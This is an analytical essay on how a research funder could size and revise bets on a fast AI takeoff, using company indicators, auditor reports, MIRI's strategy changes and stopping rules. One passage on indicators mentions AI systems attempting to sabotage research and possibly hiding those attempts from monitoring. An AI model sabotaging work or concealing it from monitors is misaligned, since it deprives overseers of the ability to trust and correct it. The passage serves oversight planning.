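| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Running AI takes a large and growing share | Staff and experiments still take nearly all of it |
| AI's share of technical advances | Rises while advances come faster | Rises while advances come at the old pace |

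The spending figures could be especially useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite research implying that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds as much AI labour as running 15% to 30% more AI. If running AI accounts for a tenth of research spending, each point adds only 1.5% to 3% to total research effort. Their threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration is an increase of about 15% in total research effort per point. Running AI would have to account for half of research spending to reach that threshold at the higher estimate, and all of it at the lower one.

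OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, but the new share could be 2%, which would mean the feedback loop through AI labour is very weak, or 60%, which would mean the loop could be close to sustaining itself. Publishing the share as well as its growth would therefore be far more useful to a funder. Even then, the share would be only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that companies divide their spending efficiently.

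Algorithmic efficiency can also grow faster without any improvement in the returns to research effort, for example when it grows twice as fast because the company has doubled its effort. Companies would have to publish both efficiency growth and research effort, and measure efficiency at several scales, for anyone to estimate what would happen with fixed hardware.

### What governments and auditors could learn

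Companies may refuse to publish such figures because competitors could use them. Chan and colleagues therefore propose standardised reports to governments and independent auditors. They say current reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what to measure.

Their proposed reports would cover three subjects. Evidence about how likely an explosion is, such as how much computing power or long training runs limit progress, would help a funder decide how large the fast-takeoff bet should be before an explosion begins. She should increase the bet if these bottlenecks are loosening and reduce it if they are tightening. If there is evidence that an explosion has begun, such as a sharp rise in the pace of algorithmic progress, she should expand the small team. Evidence about oversight would help her choose what the team should work on.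 If AI systems make more of the important research decisions and companies check fewer of them, she should put more money into methods for supervising automated research.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could require outside evaluation of AI systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside companies, as the US nuclear regulator places inspectors at power stations. Either measure could shorten the delay between an acceleration and the first warning. If the reports are confidential, though, a funder would need the auditors to publish at least a conclusion, such as whether the pace of progress has doubled since the last report.

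*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators that companies could start to track. Several of them bear on takeoff speed.

| Indicator | Result favouring a larger fast-takeoff bet | Result favouring a smaller one | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone compared with people and AI together | AI alone does as well | People still improve the results a lot | Depends on the tasks and people's skill |
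| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Falls faster each year | Falls at the same pace or more slowly | The causes are hard to separate |
| How researchers spend their time | More directing and checking of AI, with faster progress | The same change, without faster progress | Software can't record people thinking |
| Number of researchers | Falls while progress speeds up | Stays high because people limit progress | Also depends on funding and hiring |
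| Computing power's share of research spending | Rises because AI is replacing staff | Rises because experiments need more chips | The share alone fits both explanations |

Several of these indicators are ambiguous by themselves, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using them in combination. They point out that people may become more valuable shortly before full automation, because people still do the work that limits everything else. A company might therefore hire more researchers right up until it needs none. For the spending share, a record of what the chips are doing would separate the two explanations.

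Other indicators would change a project's value even if the probability of a fast takeoff stayed the same. Companies could compare how much AI helps safety researchers with how much it helps the teams that make models more capable. If it helps both equally, automated safety research might keep up with capabilities during a takeoff. If it helps safety researchers much less, work that people finish before the takeoff becomes more valuable, and the fast-takeoff bet should get a larger share of the portfolio.

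Companies could also test how often their monitoring catches an AI instructed to sabotage research, and count real sabotage attempts and errors that the monitoring missed. If attempts rise, that is a reason to spend more on oversight whether takeoff is fast or gradual. A fall is harder to interpret, because AI systems might be behaving better or hiding more attempts.

The paper rates test scores and staff surveys as the easiest to collect. Tracking errors in AI's work and detecting real sabotage would take more effort. A funder doesn't always have to wait for companies, because outside groups can use public sources to estimate how many staff companies have and how much computing power they use. These groups could also design surveys and build the software for tracking researchers' time.

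### How MIRI changed its bets

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its main bet several times. By its own account, it mostly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk from about 2006 to 2012. In 2013 it turned to "agent foundations", theoretical work much like the project the funder's first applicant proposed, and to helping the wider alignment field get started. From 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on new alignment projects that involved much more engineering.

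MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and started moving toward communications and governance in 2023. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication were its top priority. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it changed course because it had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and the field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

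The decision didn't depend on a new estimate of takeoff speed. An organisation can still expect a dangerous takeoff just as strongly but drop its research because it no longer expects the work to succeed in time. In the funder's example, this would mean cutting the project's payoff from 100 to 20 while leaving the probability of a fast takeoff at 0.3. MIRI also compared the research with an alternative that seemed to be getting better, which is the right comparison even for someone who disagrees with its conclusion.

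A member of MIRI's communications team wrote that the organisation still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had added a team for technical work on governance. The same person said making this change was a large part of why MIRI looked less active from outside in 2024. A reader of MIRI's strategy update suggested that the organisation may have hired its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, while policy and outreach could require quite different skills.

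About three years passed between the first cuts and the new strategy. An organisation that took that long to change direction after a fast takeoff began would be too late. This is another reason to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough to change direction.

### Paying in stages

A funder can drop a bet more easily if she pays for it in stages. Suppose she has ten projects that cost 10 each, of which three would succeed, but she doesn't know which. Funding all ten to the end costs 100, or about 33 per success. If she pays 2 for a first stage of each, and this exposes four of the seven failures, she can complete the other six for another 48. She then gets the same three successes for 68, or about 23 each.

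The saving depends on how well the first-stage results predict which projects will succeed. If they also lead her to stop one of the three that would have succeeded, she spends 60 for two successes, or 30 each, which is barely better than funding everything. Research on a fast takeoff is especially hard to judge this way because the conditions it is meant for haven't occurred. An early stage can show whether a method for supervising automated research works on today's systems, but not whether it would work on systems that improve tenfold in a year.

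Dividing a project into stages can also delay it. If each review stops work for three months, a four-stage project loses nine months, which could be most of a fast takeoff. The funder could avoid this by paying for the next stage while she reviews the last one, and by agreeing to an immediate review if certain evidence appears. Good researchers also may not leave secure jobs for a grant that lasts only six months.

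### Rules for stopping

A stopping rule states in advance what result, by what date, would lead the funder to close a project or expand it. For the small fast-takeoff team, she might adopt these:

- Close the team if two independent experiments both find that four times the computing power leads to more than 93% more progress.
- Double its budget if both find less than 26% more progress.
- Move most of her money to the team as soon as outside auditors report that a company's pace of progress has doubled twice within a year.
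- Review the decision after 18 months if none of these has happened.

The first two figures are far apart because, with a single threshold, small measurement errors could lead her to close the team one year and rebuild it the next. The rule for expanding quickly requires only one report, because waiting for a second could use up the time in which the team would be useful.

Companies mostly lack such rules for the automation of their own research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Chan, Padarath and colleagues don't set a clear level at which these indicators would mean too much risk. It also reports that Anthropic publishes several of the indicators but hasn't proposed levels that would trigger limits. Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards once AI doubles its pace of progress, but the doubling may become clear only after the automation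 has happened.

A rule can fail if the measurement it relies on fails. The best AI systems may become too capable for a test to measure, as they largely have for METR's longest tasks, or a company may choose the method that keeps its result just below the threshold. The funder should therefore specify who will do the measuring as well as what they will measure, and prefer someone who gains nothing from the result. The funder should also be free to break the rule when something unexpected happens, after writing down the reasons and asking someone outside the project to check them.

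### Researchers' attachment to their own bets

Rules matter partly because people who have spent years on a project are rarely neutral about whether it should continue. They may know more about it than anyone else, but if it closes, they could lose their jobs and their skills could become less useful. Even a small bias can have a large effect if it influences how they interpret every new result.

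Suppose a researcher starts with a 30% probability of a fast takeoff and sees ten studies, five favouring each side. Each study should shift the odds by a factor of 1.5 toward the side it favours, so the ten should cancel out. If she gives the "fast" results their full weight but finds enough fault with each "gradual" one to reduce its factor to 1.1, she ends at 67%. The process may look reasonable to her because she updated on every study. Someone attached to a gradual takeoff could make the same mistake in the other direction.

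Funders have the same problem with projects they chose. One remedy is for both sides to agree, before anyone runs a study, on how they will interpret it, including what would count as a serious flaw. Another is to let people with no stake in either project judge the result. The researchers should still explain what the judges might have missed, since an outsider can easily mistake a temporary setback for a failed approach.

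The funder can also make it easier for researchers to admit that a bet has failed. She could promise them a year of salary while they move to another project, and pay them to publish what they learned. If a team takes a tenth of her annual budget, that promise costs at most a tenth of one year's budget. Keeping the team on a failed project for five years because nobody wanted to end it would cost five times as much.
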